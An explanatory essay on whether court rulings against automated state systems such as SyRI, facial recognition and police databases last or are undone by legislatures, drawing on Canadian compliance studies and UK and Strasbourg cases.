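# Do court rulings against automated state systems last, or do legislatures undo them?

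## What courts can order, and what it means for a ruling to last

Public bodies use software to pick out likely benefit fraud, look for wanted people in a crowd and search across police files. Courts on several continents have ruled against some of these programs, or the laws behind them, mostly because they breached a right such as privacy. A ruling seldom ends the matter. The government can appeal, the legislature can pass a new law, and the agency can build another tool for the same job. How much of the ruling survives depends a good deal on the judges' reasons, the order they made, and whether the legislature can lawfully overrule them.

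An *automated state system* means a public body's use of software to match, score, identify or decide about people at scale. It need not involve machine learning. Some examples:

- The Dutch government used SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) to detect fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes, according to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*.
- South Wales Police tried out AFR Locate, which compares faces in a live camera feed with a watchlist. By the estimate in the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* (2020), it may have scanned about 500,000 faces.
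- Police in the German state of Hesse have run searches through hessenDATA, a platform that links separate databases, thousands of times a year, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023).
- A national register that checks a pensioner's fingerprint before paying out would count as well.

### The grounds, and the room each one leaves

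In *judicial review*, a judge checks whether a public body kept within the law. In many countries the judge can also check the legislature's own Acts against a constitution or a human rights treaty. The judge does not decide whether the software is good policy. A ruling against a government means that it went about something unlawfully, but often does not require it to give up what it was trying to do.

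Many of the cases are decided on privacy grounds, which in Europe usually means Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty enforced by the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. Article 8 protects private life, family life, home and correspondence. The court's *Guide on Article 8 of the Convention* (2024) sets out the test. Judges first ask whether the state interfered with the right. If it did, they ask whether the interference was "in accordance with the law", whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was "necessary in a democratic society", which involves weighing the benefit against the harm.

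A *legality ruling* means that the measure lacked a sufficiently clear basis in law. Even a state with a statute can lose on this ground, because the law must be accessible and foreseeable, define how much discretion officials have, and contain safeguards against abuse. For facial recognition, the Strasbourg judges want detailed rules on scope and use, with stronger safeguards where the recognition is live. Failing the legality test is enough for a violation, so the judges need not consider whether the measure is proportionate, though they sometimes find the two questions too closely linked to separate. A legislature that loses on legality may therefore be able to keep the software unchanged and pass a law stating precisely who may use it, on whom and with what checks. It often can't be sure that the software is proportionate, because no court has examined that question.

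A *proportionality ruling* means that the measure interferes with a right more than its aim justifies, so the legislature has to change the measure itself, not just draft the law better. In the Hesse and Hamburg case, the Federal Constitutional Court accepted that automated analysis of police data serves a legitimate purpose and that a state can, in principle, justify it. But the two laws put almost no limit on the data or the methods, and they let police run an analysis without an "identifiable danger" (roughly, specific signs that a particular harm is coming). The court said that the more the software can reveal about a person, the stronger the reason police need to use it. The legislature can therefore either require a stronger reason or narrow the data and methods until a weaker reason is enough. The court also judged the laws by what they allowed, whether or not the police yet had the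 technology to do it.

The remaining ground is unfair procedure or discrimination. In the Welsh facial recognition case, the police had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The Court of Appeal noted that there was no clear evidence that it was. Police can fix that kind of failure by running the check, and if the software passes, they can use it again unchanged. When a law does treat groups unequally, the legislature has more than one remedy. Determann and Heintzen, comparing constitutional review in Germany and the United States, list three for a law that wrongly denies a group a privilege: extend the privilege to that group, abolish it for everyone, or redraw the line on a defensible basis. German judges rarely void such a law, because the constitution does not prescribe which remedy to use.

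A single case can involve all three grounds. The Welsh claimant, Edward Bridges, won on legality because nothing clearly governed where the police could use the cameras or whom they could put on a watchlist. He also won on the equality check and on a faulty data protection assessment. The court found the police's use of facial recognition unlawful on these grounds, but he lost on proportionality because the judges thought this use of it was proportionate.

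### What the court can order

Remedies differ mainly in what happens if the government then does nothing.

A quashing order sets aside one decision, as if it had never had any force. In England and Wales the court then generally sends the matter back for a fresh decision, according to the 2025 edition of the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Admin Court Judicial Review Guide*. The agency may lawfully reach the same result again, and the software goes on scoring everybody else unless the claimant challenged its use in general. Even a claimant who proves illegality may get no order, because judges must refuse relief if it is highly likely that the result for that person would have been much the same anyway, unless there is an exceptional public interest in granting it. This rule can therefore deny relief to someone whom a human official would very likely have turned down too.

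A court can order officials to stop the practice itself, through a prohibiting order or an injunction, and officials who defy an injunction risk punishment for contempt of court. Such an order is based on the law at the time, though, so a new statute may remove the reason for it.

When a court declares a statute null, officials immediately lose the power it gave them and need the legislature to restore it. Nullity can also be partial. Determann and Heintzen describe German judgments that void a law for certain uses but leave its wording unchanged, so someone reading the statute book would not notice the difference.

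Under *suspended invalidity*, an unconstitutional law stays in force until a deadline so that the legislature can replace it. In a German case, for example, civil servants' salaries were unconstitutionally low, but voiding the salary law would have left the civil servants with no pay. *Suspended Declarations of Invalidity* (Serafin, 2022) traces the remedy to West Germany in 1958. Canada's Supreme Court adopted it in 1985, when it found every Manitoba law written only in English invalid but kept those laws in force while the province translated them. In 1992 the court tried to confine the remedy to dangers to the public, threats to the rule of law and cases where deserving people would lose a benefit, but it kept granting the remedy outside those limits. Some critics think the remedy is too deferential to parliaments, and others think it invites judges to meddle. The drawback for the person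 who brought the case is that the law that breached their rights still applies until the deadline.

In the German police data judgment, the court used both nullity and suspension. The Hesse and Hamburg provisions had essentially the same wording and the same defect. The court immediately voided Hamburg's provision, which police there had never used. Hesse's police used theirs constantly, and the court let it stay in force until 30 September 2023 at the latest, under restrictions the judges wrote, because of its importance to police work there.

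A bare declaration is the weakest remedy. The court states what the law is and orders nothing. English courts expect public bodies to comply, but ignoring a declaration is not contempt. This is what Bridges received. Weaker still is the British *declaration of incompatibility*, a formal statement that an Act of Parliament breaches human rights. The Act stays valid and in force, and the declaration does not bind even the parties to the case. (German lawyers use the same phrase for their suspended invalidity, which does bind. The two have little in common beyond the name.)

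### Who has the last word

Tushnet (2003), in *New Forms of Judicial Review and the Persistence of Rights*, contrasts two models of constitutional review. Under *strong-form review*, which he associates above all with the United States, the judges' reading of the constitution is final unless the constitution is amended. Under *weak-form review*, the legislature may openly act on a different reading. In a later article, *Relation between Political Constitutionalism and Weak-Form Judicial Review*, he notes that it may even pass the same statute again if it reasonably believes the statute is constitutional. Canadian legislatures can use an *override clause* to apply a law despite listed rights, and the British Parliament can leave an Act unchanged after a court rules against it.

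Gardbaum (2013), in *The New Commonwealth Model of Constitutionalism*, draws the dividing line more exactly, by who has the final legal word on the particular law in the case. Whether the legislature later tries something similar is a separate question. After the US Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto, a device that let Congress cancel executive action, Congress wrote hundreds more into new laws. Gardbaum still counts the American system as strong-form, because the court had the last word on the veto it struck down and would have the last word on any later veto that came before it.

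Strong-form review is thus a weaker guarantee than it sounds. If a strong-form court annuls a law for vagueness, the legislature can pass a precise one, and somebody has to sue again to test it. Weak-form review may also change over time. Tushnet suspected that it would tend to revert to plain parliamentary supremacy or become strong-form review, and saw some evidence of both.

### Four outcomes

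What became of the system matters more here than what became of the lawsuit. Nearly every history ends, at least for a time, in one of these ways:

- **The system ended.** The public body stopped using it and did not replace it with an equivalent.
- **It continued under tighter rules.** Officials still use it, but the law or the practice has changed in the respect to which the judges objected.
- **It was re-authorised much as before.** The legislature or the government gave it a fresh legal footing and left that defect largely in place.
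- **The ruling was not carried out.** The defect remains and nobody with the power to cure it has acted.

Choosing between the second and third headings takes judgement, and the best guide is the defect the court identified. A British Act that Parliament leaves unchanged after a declaration of incompatibility goes under the fourth heading, even though nobody has disobeyed the court. The date also matters because a system that ended in one year can return a few years later under another name.

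### A worked example

Suppose a welfare agency uses tax, housing and electricity records to score each of two million claimants on how likely they are to have under-reported their income. Staff freeze payments to anyone who scores above a cut-off and then investigate. The agency relies on an old statutory power to "verify entitlement", and claimants never see their scores. One claimant sues and wins.

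If the claimant wins on legality, the judges have held that nobody could have foreseen from the words "verify entitlement" that the state would run people's electricity records through a scoring program. Parliament can respond with an Act that lists the records, limits who may see the score and how long the agency may keep it, and sets up an inspector. Even if the program's code stays the same, this counts as continuing under tighter rules, because the defect was loose discretion and the Act has removed it. If the Act merely lets the agency process "any data it needs", the system is back much as before.

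If she wins on proportionality, neither Act is enough, because the judges have held that going through two million people's records is too intrusive for the sums at stake. The legislature might comply by dropping the electricity data, or by scoring only claimants whose declared income doesn't match their tax file. It is less clear whether an Act that keeps all the data and all the claimants but adds safeguards would comply. Courts consider safeguards when they assess proportionality, so a court might accept it. Reasonable people will disagree about whether such an Act really reduces the intrusion, and only a *second look*, a court's review of the law passed in reply, can settle the question legally.

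Perhaps the judges objected instead to the secrecy, and to the agency's failure to check whether the score disadvantages some groups, such as single mothers. The agency can then give people its reasons, hear them before it freezes their payments, and run the check. The scoring stays as it was unless the check finds a disparity, in which case the dispute becomes one about discrimination. The agency could then stop scoring, remove the data that cause the gap, or pursue everyone else just as aggressively, which would make treatment equal but no gentler.

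Any of these rulings could end the system if the agency decides that rebuilding it would cost more than it would recover and goes back to random checks. The agency could also ignore the ruling by renaming the score a "priority indicator" and giving staff the same list as before. These two outcomes can look alike from outside for quite a while, because in both cases the old name disappears and Parliament passes no legislation.

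### Why a later law is weak evidence of evasion

A new statute does not necessarily mean that the legislature has undone a ruling. If the court found that a system lacked a legal basis, the statute may supply it. If the court suspended a finding of invalidity, it did so to give the legislature time to pass a new law. When Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found the valuation rules for property tax unconstitutional in April 2018, it gave the legislature until 31 December 2019 to rewrite them, so passing a new law was what the court required. To judge whether a ruling has lasted, it is more useful to compare the defect the court found with the provision that replaced it, and then how officials ran the system before with how they run it now.

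Even that comparison is incomplete, because judges rule only on what claimants properly put before them. In the Hesse and Hamburg case, the court examined the power to analyse data to prevent crimes and held the complaints inadmissible as far as they concerned anything else, including a related power to analyse data to avert dangers. A legislature that re-enacts such an unexamined part word for word is not evading the ruling, but one that widens it can comply fully and still end up with a larger system than it had before the lawsuit.

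## How often legislatures comply with, trim or reverse rights rulings

Courts have ruled on too few automated state systems to show reliably how often such rulings last. The nearest substitute is research that counts what legislatures do after rights rulings in general, and the most careful counts are Canadian. Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms has let judges strike down laws since 1982, and the Supreme Court does so rarely enough that a researcher can check what the legislature did after each case. The counts all show that legislatures usually respond and seldom defy a court outright. They differ on the large middle group of cases, in which a legislature accepts part of a ruling or gets what it wanted by another route.

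### The first count

Hogg and Bushell (1997), in *The Charter Dialogue between Courts and Legislatures*, searched statutes and regulations for responses to 65 rulings that had struck down a law for breaching the Charter. The sample included every such Supreme Court ruling and some from lower courts. They chose the lower-court rulings mostly because Hogg's constitutional law textbook discussed them.

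They found a legislative response in 52 cases, or 80%. In 44 cases (68%) the legislature amended the law, sometimes before the final appeal had finished. Later work sometimes misreports that 68% as the share of cases with any response. The legislature repealed the law in seven cases and used the override clause in two. Quebec's ban on English shop signs is counted under both amendments and overrides, because the province first overrode the ruling and later amended the law. Of the 52 responses, 39 came within two years of the ruling or before the litigation ended.

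Hogg and Bushell attribute the pattern to the test that Canadian judges apply to laws that limit a right. Such a law must have an important aim, be rationally connected to that aim, limit the right no more than necessary, and have proportionate effects. Nearly every law that fails does so because it limits the right more than necessary, and in explaining why, judges describe a milder law that would pass. In 1995, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a general ban on tobacco advertising but indicated that it would accept limits on "lifestyle" advertising and on advertising aimed at children. Parliament passed a law along those lines within two years. Hogg and Bushell conclude that Charter rulings often change how a legislature pursues an aim but rarely stop it from pursuing that aim.

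The search and surveillance cases are the closest to police software. The Charter protects people against "unreasonable" search, and whenever a court struck down a search law on that ground, the legislature restored the power with more safeguards. Courts first rejected the tax authorities' search power because the revenue minister, rather than a judge, issued the warrants. Parliament gave the job to judges, but in 1993 the Supreme Court struck down the new version because judges had no discretion to refuse a warrant, and Parliament then added that discretion. In 1990 the court also ruled against police who had made secret recordings without a warrant, in cases where there was no statute to strike down. Parliament responded with a law that let police get a warrant for such surveillance and, in an emergency, go ahead without one. That law mostly gave claimants what they wanted if they had sought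 a judge's prior approval for recordings, but not if they had wanted the recordings to stop.

Hogg and Bushell found that a ruling tended to be final in three situations. In the first, the right left no room for limits, as when Quebec had to admit certain children to English-language schools. In the second, the law's aim was itself unconstitutional, as with a federal Sunday-closing Act meant to enforce the Christian Sabbath. In the third, politics prevented a new law. After the court struck down Canada's abortion law in 1988, a milder replacement failed on a tied Senate vote, and Parliament did not try again. The second situation will seldom help opponents of an automated state system, because judges readily accept catching fraud or finding suspects as a legitimate aim. The third seems more promising, since a system can end if no majority wants to spend time reviving it.

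### The same rulings with a different answer

In *Six Degrees of Dialogue*, Manfredi and Kelly (1999) re-examined the Supreme Court cases on this list and concluded that only a third had led to a genuine exchange between court and legislature.

They objected that the original count gave lower-court rulings, which a higher court may reverse, the same weight as Supreme Court rulings, and that it chose them by one author's judgement of what mattered. It also counted a new statute once for each ruling it answered, and one drugs Act answered six. Their most relevant objection here is that Hogg and Bushell looked only at rulings that struck down a law. Those made up 63% of successful Charter claims in 1984–1992 but only 25% in 1993–1997, as judges ruled increasingly on what officials had done. Many disputes about software also concern officials' conduct, because an agency often starts using a program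 under some general power that nobody wants the court to void.

For their own count, Manfredi and Kelly dropped the lower courts and merged the cases that shared a reply, which left 36. In 12 of them the legislature amended the offending section after the ruling, and only these count as dialogue on their definition. The rest break down as follows:

- in five, the legislature had amended the law before the Supreme Court ruled;
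- in five, it repealed the section;
- in six, it replaced the whole Act;
- in one, the judges rewrote the law themselves;
- in seven, nothing followed.

Manfredi and Kelly's reasoning is that a legislature which deletes whatever the judges disliked is only obeying them, and they call this "Charter ventriloquism".

Hogg and Bushell used a looser test that counted any legislative action as a reply. By that test, 28 of the same 36 cases (78%) drew a reply, almost exactly the original 80%, so the two studies differ little on what legislatures did. The stricter definition also classifies some cases oddly. It counts the tobacco law as a "negative" response because Parliament passed a new Act instead of amending the old one, although Parliament kept most of what it wanted. It counts the Quebec schools case as positive, although the province had no choice.

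Ten years later, Hogg, Thornton and Wright (2007) examined 23 more invalidations in *A Reply on "Charter Dialogue Revisited"*. They report that the pattern had continued, with legislatures usually passing a new law that served essentially the same purpose. They concede one clear exception. In 1993 the court struck down a ban on voting by all prisoners, Parliament replaced it with a ban on those serving two years or more, and in 2002 the court struck that down too. The right to vote is one of the few rights the override clause does not cover, and the majority found no purpose important enough to justify the second ban.

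Emmett Macfarlane's *Dialogue or Compliance?* (2013) found that legislatures departed from the policy the court had laid down in 12 of 69 cases up to 2009, or 17%. Legislatures mostly complied or did nothing, and Macfarlane concluded that Canada has judicial supremacy in practice. Hogg and Bushell had reached nearly the opposite conclusion from many of the same rulings.

### Counting degrees of compliance

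In *Redefining Legislative Compliance*, Hughey, Ponkshe and Lawlor grade compliance as full, partial or none, instead of yes or no. Of all 313 Supreme Court rulings on Charter challenges between 2000 and 2020, only 38 ended in a remedy that bears on the wording of a law: a declaration that it is invalid, "reading in" (the judges add words) or "reading down" (they narrow its meaning). For these 38, they assessed whether the legislature's reply matched the remedy, whether it did what the court required, how large the change was and how long it took. They coded 16 replies as full compliance (42%), 17 as partial (45%) and five as non-compliance (13%).

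The 45% coded "partial" is not the share of rulings that legislatures trimmed. The category includes legislatures that kept some of what the court had condemned, but also those that complied late or went further than the court had asked. It can also include legislatures that did nothing after a vague ruling. The coding rules seem to conflict as well, since a legislature that changes its law after a vague ruling is compliant under one rule and partly compliant under another.

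*R. v. Tse* (2012), the wiretapping case in the sample, shows how much the totals depend on the coder's judgment. The Criminal Code let police intercept private communications without a warrant in an emergency. The Supreme Court accepted that police could need such a power but found that this one breached the Charter because nobody oversaw its use. Parliament responded with Bill C-55, which kept the power. Hughey and colleagues code this as partial compliance because, they say, Parliament did nothing more about oversight. But the bill required authorities to notify people whose communications police had intercepted this way, and required governments to publish annual reports on the practice. The court had objected mainly to the lack of notice, so there is a good case for coding the response as full compliance. Recoding this one case would swap the two totals, leaving 17 full and 16 partial.

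The five cases of non-compliance concerned assisted dying, sex work, mandatory minimum sentences, a sex offender registry and the confidentiality of lawyers' files. Hughey and colleagues place all five in criminal law and describe most as controversial. Full compliance was more common on technical or uncontroversial matters. Five cases are weak evidence that rulings against police systems will fare worse than rulings against benefit systems, especially since five of the partly compliant replies and several of the fully compliant ones were also in criminal law.

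The classification of a legislature's response can also change over time. After Canada's Supreme Court struck down the ban on assisted dying in 2015, Parliament legalised it only for people whose natural death was reasonably foreseeable, a condition the court had not set. A Quebec judge struck down that condition in 2019, and Parliament repealed it in 2021. A researcher would have classed Parliament's response as defiance in 2018 but as slow, grudging compliance in 2022.

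The table puts the counts side by side. Some of the shares are recalculated from the published categories.

| Study | What counts | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hogg and Bushell | Any legislative action | 52 of 65 | 80% |
| Hogg and Bushell | Law amended, before or after the final ruling | 44 of 65 | 68% |
| Hogg and Bushell | Override clause used | 2 of 65 | 3% |
| Manfredi and Kelly | Any legislative action | 28 of 36 | 78% |
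| Manfredi and Kelly | Section amended after the ruling | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Macfarlane | Reply departs from the court's policy | 12 of 69 | 17% |
| Hughey and colleagues | Full or partial compliance | 33 of 38 | 87% |
| Hughey and colleagues | Full compliance only | 16 of 38 | 42% |
| Hughey and colleagues | Non-compliance | 5 of 38 | 13% |

Figures from the same study can support opposite views of whether legislatures obey courts. Its 87% figure can be cited to show that they do, but 58% of the replies it examined were less than fully compliant, which can be cited to show that they usually fall short. In the 1997 data, a new law followed most rulings, but a legislature openly set the Charter aside in only two cases. One of these was hardly defiance, because the Supreme Court later held that the Saskatchewan law involved had been valid all along.

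None of these figures measures whether the new law cured the defect the court had found, which is what a claimant against an automated state system would most want to know. The 1997 count treats an amendment that tightens the rules the same as one that re-authorises the system much as before. The later study's grades come closer to measuring whether the defect was cured, but they also penalise lateness.

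### Outside Canada

Hogg and colleagues looked periodically for a study that followed up every law the US Supreme Court had struck down under the Bill of Rights, but by 2007 they had found none. They accept that American legislatures also reply to rulings. Most states, for instance, kept passing new death penalty laws as the court added restrictions. Two of their critics, Andrew Petter and Huscroft, suspect that replies are as common in the United States as in Canada. In *Taking Dialogue Theory Much too Seriously*, Petter disputes that frequent replies are evidence of weaker judicial review. In *Constitutionalism from the Top Down* (2007), Huscroft points out that a legislature will normally want to replace a law if it had a good reason to pass it. Hogg and colleagues reasonably call the comparison speculation, but they base their own belief that Canadian legislatures can reply more easily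 on the wording of the two constitutions, not on a count of replies.

Researchers on the European Court of Human Rights also tend to look at how quickly states comply. The court's judges cannot strike down a national law, so a state found in breach has to change the law itself, and a bad law can stay in use for years while the government promises reform. According to Hughey and colleagues, Øyvind Stiansen found that states comply sooner with these judgments when the court specifies what they must do. A count of eventual compliance would not show that difference.

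### Dialogue, obedience or loss of protection

Hogg and Bushell called the exchange of court rulings and legislatures' replies a "dialogue", a term that started a long debate. Macfarlane (2012), in *Conceptual Precision and Parliamentary Systems of Rights*, describes dialogue's central claim as the idea that a court's ruling on rights need not settle whether a policy is legitimate.

Supporters of dialogue argue that it answers an old objection to judicial review, that unelected judges should not be able to overrule elected legislatures. If the legislature can nearly always try again, judges are mostly making it consider something it had neglected, and the policy can survive with new safeguards. Hogg and Thornton (1999) describe a ruling as the start of a conversation about how to reconcile individual rights with policy for the community as a whole. On this view the Canadian surveillance cases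 went well, because police kept a useful tool and judges gained a say over its use. Some defenders would give the legislature still more room. When Parliament in effect reversed a ruling on access to complainants' private records in sexual assault trials, the Supreme Court upheld the new law in *R. v. Mills* (1999), saying that Parliament could be "a significant ally for vulnerable groups".

Critics who worry about democracy think "dialogue" is too generous a word for a relationship in which courts mostly give orders. Huscroft argues against counting legislative replies, because the cases that matter are those where the legislature disagrees with the judges about what a right means, and there it normally has to give way. Judges can also limit the room for a reply by holding that a law's aim is too weak to justify any limit on the right, or by refusing to suspend their order, so that a new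 status quo forms before the legislature can act. And a government that wants to reply has to reopen a question it had regarded as settled, which it may be unwilling to do.

Other critics worry about the people the rights protect. Roach (2007), in *Sharpening the Dialogue Debate*, supports dialogue but doubts that elected politicians will stand up for prisoners, suspected terrorists or people accused of crime. A court must hear both sides and give reasons, but a legislature can ignore anyone its majority does not need. He also notes that legislatures tend to use the preambles of reply laws to stress the worthy aim, and skip the harder question of whether a less intrusive measure would have worked. He thinks a legislature that wants to defy a ruling should have to say so by using the override clause, unless it can bring new evidence or make a genuine case for a different aim. When a reply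 law comes back to court, he wants the judges to assess it without leaning either way.

Roach's worry matters more for automated state systems than the complaint about judicial power does. These systems single out people, such as suspected benefit cheats or those on a police watchlist, who are much like the groups he has in mind, and most of them will never know that a program flagged them. The record also does not suggest that judges have often stopped a determined legislature. A bad reply to a ruling can stay in force for decades. In 1994 the Supreme Court allowed extreme intoxication as a defence to sexual assault, on constitutional grounds. Parliament removed the defence for violent offences the next year, and Manfredi and Kelly praised the new law as an excellent example of genuine dialogue. The court struck it down in 2022, after 27 years in force.

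### From the statute book to the office

Few of the rulings in these counts involve software. The closest in the newest sample are the wiretapping case, the sex offender registry case and a 2013 case about personal data collected during a strike. In the 2013 case, the court found Alberta's privacy law too strict because it stopped a union from recording people who crossed its picket line, so complying meant allowing more collection of personal data. The registry ruling came in November 2020, weeks before the study period ended, so the legislature had little time to respond within it.

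The counts also cover only legislation, and practice can be better or worse than the law suggests. Hogg and Bushell found that several of the unrepaired laws were criminal provisions that prosecutors and judges could stop applying. Those cases appear in the data as no response, even where the ruling had taken full effect. Hughey and colleagues leave out compliance by administrative bodies, so if an agency ignored a new law that complied with a ruling, the legislature would still be counted as compliant. This is a real risk with scoring programs, because the people scored usually can't see whether staff have changed the settings or stopped using the results.

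Court review can also change laws and programs without a final ruling. In 11 of the 65 cases in the 1997 study, the legislature changed the law before the final judgment, apparently because it expected to lose or preferred not to wait. Roach suggests that Canadian courts may later have struck down fewer laws partly because government lawyers had begun checking bills against the Charter before the bills reached Parliament. Programs that officials dropped or narrowed at that stage never reach court, so they are not counted, and neither are programs that officials kept so quiet that nobody sued.

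## Laws that stay in force after a rights breach is found: declarations and override clauses

British and Canadian legislatures can both keep a law that judges have found in breach of a right. In Britain the law stays in force unless ministers or Parliament change it. In Canada the legislature has to write an override into the statute, where voters can see it, and renew it every five years. British claimants therefore have weaker formal protection, but British governments have changed most of the laws that courts found in breach, sometimes after many years. Meanwhile, several Canadian provinces have begun to use the override before any court has ruled.

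### How a declaration of incompatibility works

The Human Rights Act 1998 lets British judges apply most of the rights in the European Convention. What a claimant can get depends on where the breach comes from. The Ministry of Justice's *Responding to human rights judgments* (2025), a yearly account to Parliament, sets out most of the rules, which work roughly like this:

1. Judges first try to read the Act of Parliament in a way that respects the right, "so far as possible". If they can, officials have to follow that reading and nobody needs a declaration.
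2. If officials breached the right by their own choice, or a minister did so in regulations that the Act did not require, judges can use ordinary remedies such as a quashing order.
3. If the Act itself leaves no compatible reading, the High Court or a higher court may declare it incompatible. Judges can also decline. In 2024 a Northern Irish judge found limits on challenging age assessments in asylum cases incompatible, but made no declaration on them because officials had already settled the claimant's age in the claimant's favour.
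4. The Act stays in force, even against the person who won.
5. The responsible department is expected to tell Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. Ministers can appeal, propose a new Act, propose a *remedial order* (a ministerial order that amends the Act, with Parliament's approval) or do nothing. The law does not oblige them to act, or Parliament to accept what they propose.

Most automated state systems run under broad powers that don't force officials to breach anyone's rights, so courts can apply ordinary remedies, as the Court of Appeal did with facial recognition in Wales. A declaration of incompatibility matters only once Parliament has written the offending feature into an Act. Ministers therefore have a mild incentive to put a program's details into an Act, because judges could then criticise the program but not stop it.

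A claimant who wins may wait a long time for the law to change. In December 2004 the House of Lords, then the highest court, declared that the power to detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial was incompatible with the Convention. Suspects stayed in detention until March 2005, when Parliament replaced the power with control orders, which restricted where suspects could go and whom they could meet. In 2006 a judge declared part of that scheme incompatible too, but the government won on appeal.

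Remedial orders can be slow, although they are meant to be a shortcut. In February 2024 the High Court in Northern Ireland declared several parts of an Act on killings during the Troubles incompatible, including its immunity from prosecution. Ministers proposed an order that December, the committee reported on it in February 2025, and ministers sent back an amended draft in October. Parliament had not approved it when the Ministry of Justice reported in December 2025.

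The judge in that case could also use a stronger remedy. The Windsor Framework, part of the Brexit settlement, protects certain rights in Northern Ireland, and the judge *disapplied* the provisions that breached it, which means courts stop giving them effect. The government elected in 2024 dropped the appeal against the declarations within weeks because it meant to repeal the main provisions anyway, but it took the disapplication point to the Supreme Court. It seems to have cared much more about the power to set Acts of Parliament aside than about the declarations.

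### What happened to 63 declarations

The Ministry of Justice lists every declaration that courts made between October 2000, when the power took effect, and July 2025.

| What happened | Declarations |
|---|---|
| Higher court overturned it | 13 |
| Parliament had already changed the law | 5 |
| Ministers fixed the law by remedial order | 11 |
| Parliament or ministers fixed it by other legislation | 16 |
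| Government took "various measures" | 1 |
| Pending: still open to appeal | 4 |
| Pending: ministers have proposed a remedial order | 6 |
| Pending: ministers are considering what to do | 7 |
| Government refused to act | none listed |
| **Total** | **63** |

Excluding the 13 declarations overturned on appeal, the law had changed in 32 of the remaining 50 cases. That is a strong record for a remedy that binds nobody. The backlog is also less serious than the 17 pending declarations suggest, because 12 come from two disputes, over the Troubles Act and the Illegal Migration Act 2023. Another, on protecting strikers from punishment by their employers, is among the seven under consideration, although ministers already had a clause before Parliament to fix the problem.

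On the other hand, the list has no heading for refusal, so a government that waits will appear as "considering". In May 2021 a Northern Irish judge objected to the Gender Recognition Act 2004's requirement that applicants prove they had a "disorder", a label that medical classifications had since dropped. The judge accepted that the state could ask for a diagnosis, so a small change of wording would probably be enough. Four years later the government said it "will consider" how to respond. The subject is politically awkward, which explains the delay better than any difficulty of drafting.

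The one case under "various measures" comes closest to a refusal. In 2007 a Scottish court declared the ban on prisoners voting incompatible. Ministers eventually changed the guidance so that prisoners on temporary release could vote, but left the statutory ban in place for nearly everyone else in prison. The Ministry of Justice counts the declaration as fully addressed.

Some of the remedied laws involved large files on individuals. Until 2013, official checks on people applying for sensitive jobs disclosed every conviction and caution, however old or trivial. After the Court of Appeal declared this incompatible, ministers introduced a filter that removed some old and minor entries, but anyone with two convictions still had both disclosed, whatever they were. This mechanical rule is about as close to an automated system as anything on the list. In 2016 the High Court found the filter incompatible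 too, and ministers dropped the two-conviction rule in 2020. The checks continued under tighter rules, but the first filter had kept a cruder version of the original defect, which took a second lawsuit to remove.

### Strasbourg and the police databases

A claimant who loses in the British courts, or wins only a declaration, can apply to the European Court of Human Rights. Its judgments do bind the United Kingdom in international law. The Committee of Ministers, where every Council of Europe member state has a seat, supervises compliance with each judgment until it is satisfied that the state has paid any compensation, corrected the claimant's situation and taken steps to prevent the same violation again, which take the longest.

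The United Kingdom had nine such cases pending at the end of 2024, out of 3,916 for all states except Russia. Three of the 12 British judgments under supervision at the end of July 2025 concern what the police keep in their databases.

The oldest of the three, *S and Marper*, became final on 4 December 2008. Police had arrested both applicants, who were never convicted, and refused to delete their fingerprints and DNA. The Strasbourg judges held that a blanket policy of keeping such data was disproportionate, and they pointed to Scotland, where the time limit depended on the kind of case. Parliament corrected this by copying the Scottish approach for England and Wales in the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, and by the end of October 2013, nearly five years after the judgment, officials had cleared the national databases of the profiles and prints they could no longer keep.

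The 2012 Act was not extended to ordinary police data in Northern Ireland because the devolved Department of Justice could not get the consent it needed. The Northern Ireland Assembly passed its own, broadly similar law in 2013, but the part on DNA and fingerprints has never come into force. One difficulty was that the new time limits would require police to destroy a great deal of old material, some of which might help solve killings from the Troubles. In May 2024, ministers in London made regulations that preserve this material solely for those investigations and only while they last. In September 2024, the Northern Ireland department introduced a new Justice Bill to replace the unused 2013 provisions. It would set maximum retention periods, up to 75 years for serious offences, and create an independent commissioner.

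The Assembly's committee had until March 2026 to examine the bill, and officials expected to need another 18 to 24 months after it became law. On that timetable, the limits would be unlikely to apply before late 2027, about 19 years after the judgment. That one judgment against the British state led to two of the four outcomes set out at the start. The database continues under tighter rules in England and Wales, while nobody has carried out the ruling in Northern Ireland. A count of legislative responses would not show this difference, because both places had responded by 2013.

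*Gaughran*, which became final in June 2020, extended the argument to people with convictions. Mr Gaughran had pleaded guilty to drink-driving in 2008, and police in Northern Ireland could keep his DNA profile, fingerprints and photograph for ever. The UK Supreme Court rejected his claim in 2015. The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a violation because the scheme ignored the seriousness of the offence and offered no real chance of review. The Justice Bill is meant to address this judgment too, by scheduling a review partway through long retention periods.

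England and Wales also let police hold many convicted people's DNA indefinitely. The 2012 Act did not end this because *S and Marper* concerned only people without convictions. The government mainly argues that the Data Protection Act 2018, which came too late for the court to consider, already requires police to review the data they hold periodically. The government has also agreed criteria for people who apply to have their data deleted. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on police carrying out the reviews, and the Home Office was still waiting for the results of two internal studies before deciding whether it needed to do more.

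*Catt*, which became final in April 2019, is the most instructive of the three for software. Mr Catt was a pacifist, born in 1925, with no criminal record. Police had recorded his attendance at protests in a "domestic extremism database" because the group behind some of them had a violent fringe. The Supreme Court thought the intrusion minor. The Strasbourg court accepted that police had good reason to collect the information at first, but held that they had no pressing need to keep it. Nobody considered him a danger, the entries revealed his political opinions, and the only safeguard was a review after at least six years that gave no special weight to political data. The court also rejected the argument that searching the database for every mention of him would be too burdensome, because accepting that excuse would justify future violations.

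Police deleted the last references to Mr Catt by October 2019, and he got everything he personally asked for. The unit that ran the database no longer exists, but its records moved to a counter-terrorism centre within the Metropolitan Police. A new national database, larger and better organised than the old one, has since absorbed the records of other forces. Assessors now decide whether each record is necessary and proportionate before it goes in, and the system schedules a review after six, seven or ten years. The judges were unimpressed by a six-year review, so the improvement must come mainly from the check on entry and from a revised code of practice that police published in 2023.

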